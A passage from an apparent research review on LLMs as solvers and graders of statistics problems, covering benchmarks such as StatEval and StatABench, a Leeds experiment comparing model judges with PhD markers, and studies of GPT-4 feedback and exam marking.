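GPT-5 gave the fewest wrong answers of any model, 7 out of 73, but its score of 67.1% was well below that of Grok 4.3, which gave 16 wrong answers. GPT-5 declined some questions and got 87.5% of the rest right. That figure somewhat overstates its ability, because it may have declined the questions it would have got wrong. For grading, though, declining is often better than answering wrongly, because a teacher can mark the declined answers by hand but has to search for the ones marked wrongly.

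Small differences between the models' scores mean little, because with 73 questions the margin of error on a single score is about 10 percentage points either way.

McGee and colleagues checked every question on which at most one model was marked correct, and found two errors in the answer key for the secondary-school exam. One was in a question about the kind of inference a study supported, and the other put the names of three sampling methods in the wrong order. A model that answered both questions correctly would have lost 2.7 percentage points under the original key. The check may have missed other errors, because it did not cover questions where two or more models matched the key.

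Test-makers can also lower scores on purpose. In *StatABench*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.1 scored 68.6% on 404 questions covering 18 statistical topics. To avoid questions that models might have memorised, they rewrote the textbook and online questions that two older models had both answered correctly. They kept each new version if at least one of those models failed it or an expert approved it. This makes memorisation less useful, but it also favours questions that models get wrong for any reason, including bad wording.

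One of their published examples appears to have acquired an error this way. The original true-or-false statement was that checking an experiment daily and stopping once p falls below 0.05 raises the Type I error rate above 5%, unless the analyst uses a method designed for repeated checks. This is true. A Type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. The rewritten statement adds the condition that "the effect size is non-zero", which makes the null hypothesis of no effect false, so rejecting it cannot be a Type I error. If the answer key is still "true", a model that answers "false" for this reason is marked wrong.

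McGee and colleagues also analyzed the models' explanations with a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together. The explanations from all 15 models covered similar statistical topics in similar proportions, even though the models' accuracy differed widely. For the multiple-choice questions, they found no evidence that the mix of topics differed between correct and incorrect answers. Word counts are a crude measure of reasoning, since a correct definition of the p-value and the workbook student's misreading use almost the same words. But the result suggests that an answer's statistical vocabulary tells a grader little about whether it is right.

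### Textbook problems and research proofs

StatEval is much larger than these tests. Its first version (Lu, Yang and colleagues, *StatEval*, 2025) had 13,817 textbook and exam problems and 2,374 research problems. The 2026 version has 22,262 textbook and exam problems and 84,179 proof tasks from 6,953 journal articles, according to the project's website, *Statistical Reasoning Benchmark*.

A largely automatic procedure turns each article into proof tasks. It converts the article to text, extracts each theorem with its assumptions and notation, and maps the earlier results on which the proof depends. It then writes the task at three levels of difficulty. For example, if a theorem about an estimator relies on two lemmas (smaller results proved along the way), the easy version supplies both as facts, the medium version requires the model to prove them first, and the hard version doesn't mention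 them, so the model has to work out what it needs. Human experts review a sample of the tasks.

The 2025 version does not divide problems by difficulty, and each research problem has one definite answer, such as a rate of convergence. Lu and colleagues compared models on a sample of 1,300 textbook problems and 2,000 research problems. GPT-5 had the best textbook score, 82.85%. The smaller GPT-5 mini had the best research score, 57.62%. Its lowest score, 25%, was on research problems about how large a method's error can be.

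GPT-5's 82.85% seems hard to reconcile with its 67.1% in the exam study, because most of the exam questions were introductory, while more than half of StatEval's textbook problems are for graduate students.

The format of the questions probably accounts for much of this gap. The 2025 StatEval problems are entirely text, so no model fails because it can't read a graph. On open-ended problems, Lu and colleagues also gave 40% of the marks for sound reasoning, 30% for correct steps and 30% for the final answer. A solution with sound reasoning and a wrong final answer could therefore earn 40% or more, but the same work earns nothing on a multiple-choice exam. GPT-5 was right on 87.5% of the exam questions that it did answer, which is close to its StatEval score.

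GPT-5 was also the judge for the open-ended problems in 2025, so it marked its own answers. This could have raised its score if it favoured its own work. The judge marked each solution three times and only the lowest mark counted, which tended to lower every model's score.

Developers have since released stronger models than those tested in any of these studies, and the best models are now much better at mathematics. GPT-5 mini's 57.62% on research problems is therefore a poor guide to what a current model could prove. It is less clear how much models have improved at choosing methods and interpreting results, because an analyst can do the mathematics perfectly and still have chosen an unsuitable test.

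### How a model marks StatEval's proofs

Since no program can check these proofs by matching a final number, they need an LLM judge. For its 2026 version, StatEval describes a marking procedure with two routes:

1. A selector model compares the solution with the proof in the article. It labels the solution "aligned" if it follows the same strategy, and "divergent" if it takes a different route that might also be valid.
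2. If the solution is aligned, the judge compares it with a list of small steps taken from the reference proof and gives credit for each completed step. A solution that completes three of five equally weighted steps would get 0.6.
3. If the solution is divergent, the judge assesses it independently of those steps. It considers whether the argument is coherent and technically precise and, where the task has a definite final answer, whether that answer is right.

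The second route keeps the judge from failing a valid proof just because it differs from the published one. But the selector can make mistakes. If it labels an original proof "aligned", the proof loses marks for omitting steps it doesn't need. If it labels a faulty version of the published proof "divergent", the judge has to find the fault without comparing the proof with the correct steps.

The 2025 rule of taking the lowest of three marks partly protected against occasional marks that were too high, but it also penalised good solutions whenever the judge mistakenly gave one low mark. For example, marks of 1, 1 and 0.3 average 0.77, but the rule gives 0.3. The rule doesn't help if the judge misses the same gap in a solution every time.

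The accuracy of the proof scores therefore depends on the accuracy of the judge. As a simplified example with invented error rates, suppose the judge passes or fails whole proofs. If it passes 95% of valid proofs and 30% of invalid ones, a reported score of 57.62% means that only about 42% of the proofs are valid. If it passes 80% of valid proofs and 5% of invalid ones, the same score means that about 70% are valid. Readers need to know the judge's real error rates to interpret the score.

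Comparisons between the easy and hard versions of the 2026 tasks need similar caution, because the judge may not make errors at the same rate on both. Without the lemmas, a model is more likely to write a proof that differs from the reference, so the judge probably marks more of the hard proofs without help from the reference steps.

The main text of Lu and colleagues' paper includes no comparison of GPT-5's marks with human marks, so readers cannot estimate how often GPT-5 was wrong.

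*StatABench* has 404 short questions and 30 problems from modelling competitions, for which AI systems write full statistical reports. Zhu, Ding and colleagues compared three possible judges with human raters on reports by one of these systems. Agreement with the raters (Fleiss' kappa, averaged over seven criteria) was 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.25 for GPT-5 and 0.19 for Grok-4. The researchers chose Gemini 3 Pro, but its agreement fell to 0.41 on reports by a second system.

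These kappas probably understate agreement somewhat, because the researchers divided the scores into 12 bands and counted scores in neighbouring bands as complete disagreement. As with the legal analyses discussed earlier, the averages agreed much more closely than the scores for individual reports. On the second system's reports, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 61.86 out of 100 and the human raters gave 61.17. The three judges also differed so much that one strong model's results cannot be assumed to hold for another. GPT-5's weak agreement is relevant to StatEval, which used it as the judge in 2025, although rating a long report is a different task from marking a solution against a reference.

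### The errors models typically make

The models' most consistent weakness across these tests is choosing or applying the wrong method. Some *StatABench* questions require a model to call statistical software. Zhu, Ding and colleagues examined 38 of these that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong and the older Qwen2.5-72B got right. In 19 cases, DeepSeek-V3 called the wrong statistical function or omitted one it needed, once looking for outliers when the question required a test of variances. Another 10 failures were technical, such as answers in the wrong format.

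In the remaining 9 cases, DeepSeek-V3 ran the right analysis but drew a conclusion that the output did not support. The workbook student made the same kind of error. The sample is small and contains only questions that another model could answer, so the proportions may not hold for DeepSeek-V3's errors in general.

Some of these failures also depended on the software around the model. On the 198 practical questions, DeepSeek-V3 scored 53.54% in the basic set-up and 85.35% in CrewAI, a system for coordinating AI agents. A low score in one set-up therefore does not prove the model lacks the statistical knowledge.

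In *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) separated tasks by the kind of claim an analyst wants to make. Descriptive tasks require summarising the data at hand, inferential tasks require using a sample to judge a claim about something broader, with a measure of uncertainty, and causal tasks require working out how an intervention would change an outcome. GPT-5.4 scored 94.75% on open-ended descriptive tasks, 67.25% on inferential ones and 52.75% on causal ones. The researchers used the same artificially generated datasets for every kind of task, so messier data does not explain the lower scores on inferential and causal tasks.

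They also recorded the first error in each incorrect answer. Weaker models often picked the wrong variables. Stronger models did this less often and failed later in the analysis, by using an unsuitable method or misjudging how variables were related. On inferential tasks, the error rate across models was 23.0% for methods and 10.2% for unsupported conclusions. Unsupported conclusions were more common on these tasks than on any other kind. Because only the first error counted, an answer that used the wrong test and then misinterpreted its result was recorded only as a method error. The 10.2% therefore probably understates how often the models misinterpreted a result.

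A model that often chooses unsuitable methods needs guidance on which methods are acceptable before it grades anyone's choice. StatQA provides some evidence that written guidance helps. With one worked example, GPT-4o scored 49.36%, and adding the summary of when each method applies raised this to 64.83%. On contingency tables, which count how often categories occur together, its score rose from 26.56% to 65.23%. But many of its remaining errors were applicability errors, so GPT-4o did not always apply the rules it was given.

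## An experiment in which models and statistics PhD students marked the same answers

How well a model solves problems is only an indirect guide to how well it grades answers. At the University of Leeds, Nagarkar and colleagues tested statistics grading directly by having PhD students and three language models mark the same answers with the same rubric.

### The questions, the answers and the markers

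The researchers describe a collection of 2,000 statistical questions. They adapted 63% from open-access teaching materials and 34% from textbooks, and wrote the other 3% themselves. They kept 50 questions out of the training material to use in the test.

Five models each answered the 50 questions, giving 250 answers. Two were LLaMA-3 8B and Mistral-Nemo 7B as their developers released them. Two were the same models after fine-tuning on statistical material with LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The fifth was DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 7B, which its developers had already trained for mathematical reasoning. All five are small, and the researchers could fine-tune them on a graphics card with about 15 GB of memory.

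Three PhD students from the university's statistics department supplied the human marks. The markers scored each answer from 0 to 5 for correctness, explanation and reasoning, which count for 40%, 35% and 25% of the weighted total. The researchers then averaged the markers' scores.

The judges were the fine-tuned LLaMA, the fine-tuned Mistral and DeepSeek, so each also marked its own answers. The prompt contained an instruction to act as a professor of statistics, the question, a reference solution, the answer to be marked and the rubric. Judges could award half marks. The prompt described a mark of 3.5 to 4 as "mostly correct with only minor issues" and 0.5 to 1 as "mostly wrong or unclear".

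### A wrong solution that earned 3.5 out of 5

One question was a classic problem called the gambler's ruin. A gambler starts with $50 and bets $1 at a time on a fair coin, stopping at $0 or $200. What is the probability of reaching $200 first?

Let y(n) be that probability when the gambler has n dollars. After one flip the gambler has either n − 1 or n + 1 dollars, with equal chances, so

y(n) = ½y(n − 1) + ½y(n + 1)

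Rearranging gives y(n + 1) − y(n) = y(n) − y(n − 1). Each extra dollar therefore raises the probability by the same amount. Since y(0) = 0 and y(200) = 1, that amount is 1/200, and y(50) = 50/200 = 0.25.

The answer that DeepSeek had to mark (the prompt calls it the student solution, though a model wrote it) gave 0.0519. It began by treating the problem as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. This is a reasonable start, but almost everything after it is wrong:

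- It used only five states, $0, $50, $100, $150 and $200, although the gambler bets $1 at a time. This shortcut can work, because a gambler with $50 is equally likely to reach $0 or $100 first, but the solution did not explain why.
- Its table of transition probabilities had a first row that added up to ½ instead of 1, and a last row that sent a gambler who had reached $200 straight to $0.
- It gave the starting position as [0, 1], which has two entries for five states. The right vector is [0, 1, 0, 0, 0].
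- It then looked for the chain's stationary distribution, a set of probabilities that stays the same from one step to the next. This has nothing to do with which end the gambler reaches first.
- The five probabilities it reported add up to 0.9. They can't have come from solving its own equations either, because with the table as written the only solution is zero for every state.

DeepSeek gave this solution 3.5 each for correctness, explanation and reasoning. It proposed changing only the starting position, to [1, 0], because the gambler starts with $50, not $0. But the first state in the list is $0, so [1, 0] would start the gambler at $0. DeepSeek judged the rest of the solution correct, although the reference solution in its prompt ended with 0.25.

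Nagarkar and colleagues also print DeepSeek's marks for a correct answer. The question asks for the probability of drawing exactly two white balls in four draws, with replacement, from an urn of three white and three black balls. The probability is 6 × (½)⁴, or 3/8. The answer derived this correctly, and DeepSeek found no fault with it but gave it 4.5 on every criterion. That is only one mark more than an answer with an irrelevant method and a wrong result received. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate failures, so the examples do not show how often such marks occur.

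### How closely the marks agreed

The table compares each judge's weighted totals with the students' averages over all five models' answers. It also includes four automatic measures for assessing generated text. The last column converts Kendall's tau into the percentage of answer pairs for which a measure's order matched the students'.

| Judge or measure | Mean absolute error | Wilcoxon p-value | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the students' order |
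|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned LLaMA | 0.625 | 0.055 | 0.536 | 77% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 0.645 | 0.076 | 0.482 | 74% |
| DeepSeek | 0.889 | 0.750 | 0.298 | 65% |
| BLEU | 3.092 | below 0.001 | 0.098 | 55% |
| SBERT similarity | 1.177 | below 0.001 | 0.082 | 54% |
| Perplexity | 1.661 | below 0.001 | 0.026 | 51% |
| BERTScore | 1.073 | below 0.001 | 0.022 | 51% |

Guessing would match the students' order for 50% of pairs. All three judges did better, while the four automatic measures were barely better than guessing. Even the best judge reversed the students' order for almost one pair in four.

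With 250 answers, a tau within about 0.08 of zero could easily arise by chance. The true margin is probably wider, because the five answers to each of the 50 questions are not independent. The gap between DeepSeek and the other two judges is large enough to be credible, but the 0.054 gap between LLaMA and Mistral is too small.

Pooling answers from several models can inflate a correlation. Fine-tuned models write better answers, so a judge that simply scored their answers higher would order many pairs correctly, even if it couldn't tell one model's good answers from its bad ones. Calculating tau separately for each model's answers can rule this out. Mistral's average tau across the five sets was 0.484, almost the same as its pooled 0.482. DeepSeek's average was only 0.237, so part of its pooled 0.298 probably came from telling the models apart.

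### Why similar wording is weak evidence of correct reasoning

BLEU counts the short runs of words that an answer shares with the reference solution. This can be misleading, as in the gambler's ruin problem. A shorter correct solution uses the fact that the game is fair, so the gambler's expected final capital must equal the $50 they started with. This gives 200p = 50 and p = 0.25. The argument shares few words with the reference solution, which is about a Markov chain, its states and its transition probabilities. The wrong solution uses all of those terms, so BLEU would probably give it a higher score.

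Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model and doesn't use the reference solution. A wrong derivation written in standard textbook language can be highly predictable.

SBERT and BERTScore were meant to improve on word counts by comparing meaning. Both use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a piece of text, placed so that texts used in similar ways have similar numbers. SBERT compares one embedding for each whole text. BERTScore works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. It matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities:

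Score = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, kⱼ)

Here m is the number of tokens in the first text, hᵢ and kⱼ are token embeddings from the two texts, and cos is cosine similarity, which is at most 1. The averaging hides small but decisive errors. If 99 tokens of a 100-token solution match perfectly and the remaining token, a wrong number, has a best match of 0.7, the score is 0.997.

BERTScore is particularly weak at comparing numbers. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested it on financial sentences that differed only in their numbers. Statements that a company's revenue had increased by 2% and by 20% had a similarity of 0.97. Increases of 4% and 40% scored as more similar (0.976) than increases of 3.56% and 4% (0.964). One reason is that the tokenizer splits 3.56 into pieces, so BERTScore never handles it as a single quantity.

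Probability notation causes the same problem. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a BERTScore of 0.91 for the answer P(Y) when the correct expression was P(Y | X). The workbook student's misreading is even harder to catch this way, because P(result | null hypothesis) and P(null hypothesis | result) contain the same symbols, and a measure that only counts shared symbols treats them as identical.

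Unlike these measures, an LLM judge can read 0.0519, compare it with 0.25 and conclude that the answer is wrong. DeepSeek did not do this for the gambler's ruin, but the tau values suggest that the judges made such comparisons correctly often enough to beat the text measures easily.

The model judges did not beat BERTScore on every set of answers. On the original LLaMA's answers, BERTScore's tau for correctness was 0.338, against 0.319 for the Mistral judge and −0.050 for DeepSeek. Each figure is based on 50 answers and has a margin of roughly 0.2 either way, so the gap between BERTScore and Mistral is too small to show that either is better. DeepSeek's result is more worrying, because it had the right answers and still could not rank this set by correctness.

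For some statistical questions, a formal check is better than either approach. He and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether a model's expression can be turned into the correct one using the rules of probability and causal inference. On one set of answers from a small Mistral model, the program accepted 94% of the expressions, an LLM judge accepted 80% and exact text matching accepted 58%. But such a program can only check expressions, and much of a statistical answer is prose.

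### The best solver was the worst judge

The students rated DeepSeek's answers highest, with an average of 4.443 out of 5, compared with 4.314 for the fine-tuned Mistral and 3.570 for the fine-tuned LLaMA. As a judge, though, DeepSeek had the largest error and the lowest tau of the three models on every criterion and on the total. LLaMA's marks were closest to the students', although its own answers scored lowest.

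The reference solutions may explain part of this. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) treats judging without a reference solution as solving the problem again. In the Leeds experiment, the prompt included the correct answer, so skill at solving the problem mattered less.

Unlike DeepSeek, LLaMA and Mistral were also trained on statistical solutions from the same project, which may have made them more familiar with the form of the reference solutions. The effect of this training cannot be separated from other differences between the models, because the original LLaMA and Mistral were not used as judges.

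Three judges are too few to support a general rule, because even if solving and judging were unrelated, the best of three solvers would be the worst judge one time in three. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* and found that better solvers tended to be better judges. The correlation between a model's accuracy as a solver and its accuracy as a judge was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 in programming.

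Those correlations probably overstate the link. Each judge compared its own answer with another model's, and only pairs with exactly one correct answer counted. A judge that always chose its own answer would therefore look more accurate the better it was at solving, without exercising any judgement. When Qwen2.5-72B, the most capable of the 11, got a mathematics problem wrong and the other model got it right, it still preferred its own answer 86% of the time. *S2J* (2025) supports the more modest conclusion that solving ability limits judging ability but models often misjudge problems they can solve.

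DeepSeek also had the highest Wilcoxon p-value, 0.750. Nagarkar and colleagues treat a high p-value as a sign of good agreement, so by that standard DeepSeek, the worst judge, would rank first. Its marks were off by almost 0.9 on average, but some were too high and others too low, and the test doesn't detect errors that cancel out.

The test also detects smaller biases in more accurate judges. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped and independent, a judge with a mean absolute error of 0.889 over 250 answers must have an overall bias of about 0.14 marks before the result is likely to be significant. For LLaMA, whose errors are smaller, about 0.10 is enough. On the reasoning criterion, LLaMA had a p-value below 0.001 and a tau of 0.476, while DeepSeek had a p-value of 0.783 and a tau of 0.210. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) similarly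 warns that a model's marks can have the same distribution as human marks without separating strong work from weak.

### Leniency and the compressed scale

Nagarkar and colleagues conclude that their judges tend to mark wrong answers too high, while DeepSeek's p-value gives no sign that it is generous overall. A compressed marking scale would explain both findings. Suppose the gambler's-ruin solution deserves 1 mark and the urn solution deserves 5. DeepSeek's marks of 3.5 and 4.5 are then 2.5 too high and 0.5 too low. With errors of that size, five flawless answers would offset one very bad one, and the average would look right.

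The evidence that this happens regularly is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The researchers do not report average errors separately for good and bad answers, which would settle the question. They rely on the worked example and on their observation that the judges agreed better with the students about the better models' answers. That pattern mostly holds for DeepSeek, which had a tau of 0.370 on its own highly marked answers and 0.017 on the original Mistral's. It does not hold for the fine-tuned Mistral, which had a tau of 0.546 on the original Mistral's answers, which had the second-lowest marks, and 0.411 on DeepSeek's, which had the highest. A low tau also doesn't show whether a judge's marks were too high or too low, since a judge that marked weak answers at random would have one too.

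The same limitation affects the finding that DeepSeek was "fairer to its own output", which is based on its tau being highest for its own answers. That tau would not change if DeepSeek gave each of its own answers one extra mark.

### Missing figures, ties and rescaled scores

Nagarkar and colleagues write that the markers mostly agreed, especially on correctness, but disagreed considerably about some models. The most important omission is a measure of that agreement, without which readers cannot tell whether a tau of 0.536 is close to what another PhD student would achieve or far below it. For a rough comparison, a judge in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) reached a tau of 0.71 using an expert's reference answer and a scale from 0 to 5. That judge only had to check whether an answer covered the reference's main teaching points,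 which is probably easier than checking a derivation.

The way the researchers broke ties may have lowered the judges' tau values. Half marks produce many ties, and the researchers broke them by adding a tiny random number to each score. If a judge and the students all rate two answers as equally good, the pair is ordered at random in the two rankings, which then disagree half the time.

*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example of how much this can matter. People score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One automatic grader scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, separating six pairs that people had tied. Breaking ties at random would give the first grader a tau of 0.47 on average and the second 0.60, although the first is clearly better. *Ties Matter* recommends using the share of pairs that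 a grader orders or ties correctly, which is 0.93 for the first and 0.60 for the second.

In their translation data, a judge based on GPT-4 gave tied scores to between 47% and 70% of pairs, and the Leeds researchers modelled their procedure on that judge. Ties may have lowered DeepSeek's tau the most. In both published examples it gave the same mark on all three criteria, so the weighted total was a multiple of one half, which makes ties more likely. Nobody can calculate how much of its low tau the ties explain without knowing how many there were.

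The mean absolute errors depend on how the researchers rescaled the automatic measures. To match the students' scale, they set each measure's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 5, so one unusual answer can shift the scores of all the others. For example, BLEU scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.80 become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 5. Three answers end up near the bottom of the scale because the fourth copied the reference's wording. We can therefore learn little about BLEU from its error of 3.092. The tau values can still be compared, because rescaling keeps the answers in the same order.

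The researchers do not make clear whether they also rescaled the LLM judges' marks, which were already out of 5. If they did, a 3.5 from a judge whose marks ran from 2 to 5 would have become 2.5. The published errors would then be based on marks that were more spread out than the ones the judge gave, and could hide that the judge used only part of the scale.

LLaMA's and Mistral's scores had a correlation of 0.851 with each other, while their correlations with DeepSeek's were 0.436 and 0.555. For roughly bell-shaped scores, 0.851 corresponds to a tau of about 0.65, which is higher than either judge's tau with the students. The two judges therefore probably share errors that the students did not make, which is expected because they were fine-tuned on the same kind of material.

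Some of the reference solutions may also have been poor guides for marking. The dataset's sample question asks which hypotheses a company should test before buying cable sheaths. Its reference solution states the hypotheses and the possible errors correctly, but its conclusion and one of its steps ("Explain why testing these hypotheses is relevant for ensuring product quality") are instructions to the solver, so a judge has no explanation there to compare with an answer.

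The paper's table of topics also does not match its stated total of 2,000 questions. The table lists 400 questions on probability, 350 on hypothesis testing, 450 on regression, 225 on time series and 200 on analysis of variance and Bayesian statistics, which add up to 1,625. The other 375 may be on descriptive statistics, which the researchers elsewhere include among the topics but which has no row in the table. The marking results do not depend on this total because they are based on the 50 test questions.

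The researchers also write that Mistral did slightly better than LLaMA on mean absolute error, but LLaMA has the lower error in their results table on all three criteria and on the total. They chose Mistral as the judge for their future work because it had the highest tau on three of the five sets of answers and never failed badly, though LLaMA would have been about as easy to defend.

The abstract compares the fine-tuned models' performance to that of a statistics student. The experiment can't support this comparison, because the PhD students marked answers and the study reports none that they wrote themselves. There is good evidence that LLM judges are far better than BLEU or BERTScore, but those measures set a very low standard for marking statistics.

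### Evidence from stronger judges

The experiment shows that a small model can be given the correct solution and still approve a wrong one. It does not show how often a frontier model would do this, and newer small models may do better. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of answers from a stronger and a weaker model, mostly in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The best judges, including the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, stayed accurate on both sets, while weaker judges' accuracy depended more on which model had written the answers.

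In the closest later work in statistics, Zhu and colleagues compared much stronger judges on *StatABench* reports, which had no reference solutions. Agreement with the human raters varied with both the criterion and the judge. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa was 0.69 for how well a report used its data but 0.32 for the depth of its analysis. GPT-5's ranged from 0.05 for the report's structure to 0.39 for the rigour of its modelling.

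Frontier models now agree with one another almost completely when they judge only whether a final answer is right. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged 1,540 answers to puzzles, and each pair of models agreed on 95% to 97% of them. A judge that reliable would probably notice the difference between 0.0519 and 0.25, but it might still give too much credit for the reasoning.

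*RealMath-Eval* (2026) suggests that this remains a risk. It tested how well recent models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, marked mathematics solutions written by people. No model gave exactly the expert's mark more than 38% of the time, and at least 26% of each model's marks were severe misjudgements. In its worst disagreements with the experts, Gemini 3 Pro tended to accept roughly correct work, while the experts had marked more strictly for rigour and the severity of errors.

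## Comparisons with instructors marking students' work

In the Leeds experiment, models wrote the answers. Students make different mistakes, write less tidily and are affected by the marks they receive, so researchers have also compared models with the people who normally mark students' work. Few of these comparisons come from statistics courses.

### Feedback on a statistics exam

Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, studied a mock exam in an introductory statistics course at LMU Munich. Seventy students worked through 38 questions on an online platform. The platform sent each answer to GPT-4 with the question, the scoring guidelines and the instructors' solution, and GPT-4 wrote feedback for the student. One of the researchers, who also grades the course's real exam, read all 2,389 pieces of feedback and flagged any that might mislead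 or confuse a first-semester student.

About 93% of GPT-4's feedback was sound. The other 167 pieces each contained at least one error, and 137 of those were responses to wrong answers. GPT-4 made errors in about 11% of its feedback on wrong answers and under 3% of its feedback on right ones.

Two mistakes, each on a single question, account for 64 of the 167. In 34 cases, GPT-4 calculated quartiles from an earlier table instead of the new one the question referred to. In the other 30, it treated a regression variable that recorded whether a household had children (1 for yes, 0 for no) as the number of children. That reading makes the coefficient a difference per child, when it is actually the difference between households with and without children.

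Students could easily notice some of the errors. In ten cases, GPT-4 rejected the correct answer of 0.3021 euros because the instructors' solution said 30 cents. Other errors were harder to spot, such as eight explanations that confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal ones. Herklotz and colleagues worry most about these "silent" errors. In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of respondents rated the feedback useful, but their ratings could not account for errors they did not notice.

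The 7% includes mistranslated German words, and the researchers did not compare GPT-4's points with an instructor's, so it does not measure how often GPT-4 gave wrong marks. It may also be too low, because a second researcher checked only the feedback that the first had flagged and so would not have caught errors the first missed.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ippisch, Herklotz and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the next year's students, examined what the feedback contained instead of counting errors. GPT-4 explained the underlying concept in only 3.6% of cases, while the newer GPT-4o did so in 20% to 25%, depending on the prompt and on whether the researchers had fine-tuned it. Nearly all the feedback stated whether the answer was right and why, but a student who has misread a p-value probably also needs an explanation of what a p-value is.

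### Marks for statistical answers

Before today's chatbots, Lloyd, Beckman and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to mark short answers in statistics, as described in *Foundations for AI-Assisted Formative Assessment Feedback for Short-Answer Tasks in Large-Enrollment Classes*. The answers came from 1,935 introductory students responding to six questions, and people labelled them incorrect, partly correct or correct. The network was trained on about 5,200 of these answers. Its agreement with three human raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while the raters' QWK with one another ranged from 0.79 to 0.83. One rater re-marked answers after seven years and reached a QWK of 0.88 with their own earlier marks.

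The test was probably easier than ordinary marking because it had few borderline answers, where a second opinion is most useful. The researchers deliberately filled the test set with answers on which the human raters agreed, and 458 of its 653 answers had unanimous labels from three or four raters.

An LLM can grade students' work using a rubric and an example instead of thousands of marked answers. Bologna and Vaiman (2025), in *The potential use of AI for conducting follow-up assessments*, tried this with reports in which psychology students in Argentina calculated and interpreted basic statistics. They gave ChatGPT-5 a report worth full marks and guidance on each task. Its total marks correlated with those of three professors at 0.65 to 0.77, and the professors' marks correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.79.

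The correlation of 0.77 looks close to the expert ceiling, but with only nine reports, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Bologna and Vaiman list separate calibration and test sets as a next step, so they may have adjusted the guidance using the same nine reports they tested it on. Larger comparisons with recent models come from other subjects.

### A mathematics exam under two marking policies

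Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, had six model configurations mark a university exam in discrete mathematics. About 28 students had answered seven open-ended questions on topics including proofs, algorithms and probability. The researchers initially used a strict marking policy that required explicit evidence and complete justification. The preliminary marks looked too harsh, so they added a liberal policy that gave credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation or presentation.

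The table shows the mean absolute error against the human marks, first averaged over the seven questions and then for the exam total.

| Model | Per question, strict | Per question, liberal | Exam total, strict | Exam total, liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended | 2.48 | 1.88 | 12.66 | 8.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.50 | 2.01 | 12.46 | 8.16 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro Extended | 2.22 | 1.89 | 14.70 | 11.79 |
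| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 2.29 | 1.87 | 15.96 | 11.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.52 | 2.02 | 16.29 | 11.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.49 | 2.11 | 18.39 | 13.75 |

The liberal policy brought every model closer to the human marks, but the errors remained large. The smallest average error was 8 marks, more than a quarter of the gap between the best and worst students' totals, which was about 30 marks judging from the published error figures. On single questions, no configuration matched the human mark exactly more than 22% of the time on average.

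Errors on single questions can cancel in the total if some marks are too high and others too low. They hardly did for ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking under the strict policy. Its error of 2.29 per question adds up to 16.0 over seven questions, and its error on the total was 15.96. This suggests that it marked a given student either consistently too high or consistently too low. The totals call for some caution, however, because Claude Sonnet 4.6's error on the total under the strict policy (18.39) is larger than the sum of its seven question errors (17.4), which should not happen if each total is the sum of the seven marks.

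The models' ranking of students did not improve along with their accuracy. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation between its totals and the human totals fell from 0.58 under the strict policy to 0.34 under the liberal one. With only 28 students, though, the 95% intervals are about 0.26 to 0.78 and −0.04 to 0.63, so the fall may be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.7's correlation barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.46.

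The effect of the liberal policy also depended on the question. On the fifth question, it cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's error from 2.50 to 1.18 and raised its correlation from 0.52 to 0.82. On the seventh, the model's error rose from 2.61 to 2.93 and its correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.08. An instructor who checked only the average would have missed this difference. The researchers did not try the liberal policy on a second exam, where the strict one might have suited the instructor better.

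### Why agreement differs so much between courses

Two studies that describe their grader as GPT-4o reached almost opposite results. *LLM-as-a-Grader* (Byun, Rajwal and Choi, 2025) used it in an undergraduate computational linguistics course, and *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation* (Jade and Yartsev, 2025) used it in a postgraduate medical course. The second study also gives the model's technical name as "gpt-4-turbo", so the two studies may have used different models.

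| | Computational linguistics | Mechanical ventilation |
|---|---|---|
| Work marked | 258 quizzes, each with 10–16 short answers | 557 answers about clinical cases |
| Human markers | Two teaching assistants, who divided the work | One expert |
| Marking instructions | Full marks for one or two key ideas | The course's usual rubrics |
| Agreement | Correlation of 0.98 | Intraclass correlation of 0.086 |
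| Model's average mark minus human average | −0.055, on quizzes averaging 2.31 | −1.34 out of 10 |
| Size of individual differences | Same quiz total in 55% of cases | More than 1 mark in 63% of cases |

An intraclass correlation is near 1 when most of the variation in marks comes from differences between answers, and near 0 when it comes from the graders. The 0.086 includes a constant gap between graders as disagreement. Excluding that gap raises the correlation only to 0.269, so adding 1.34 to every mark would still have left agreement low. Running the model again would not have helped either, because its marks hardly varied across five sessions.

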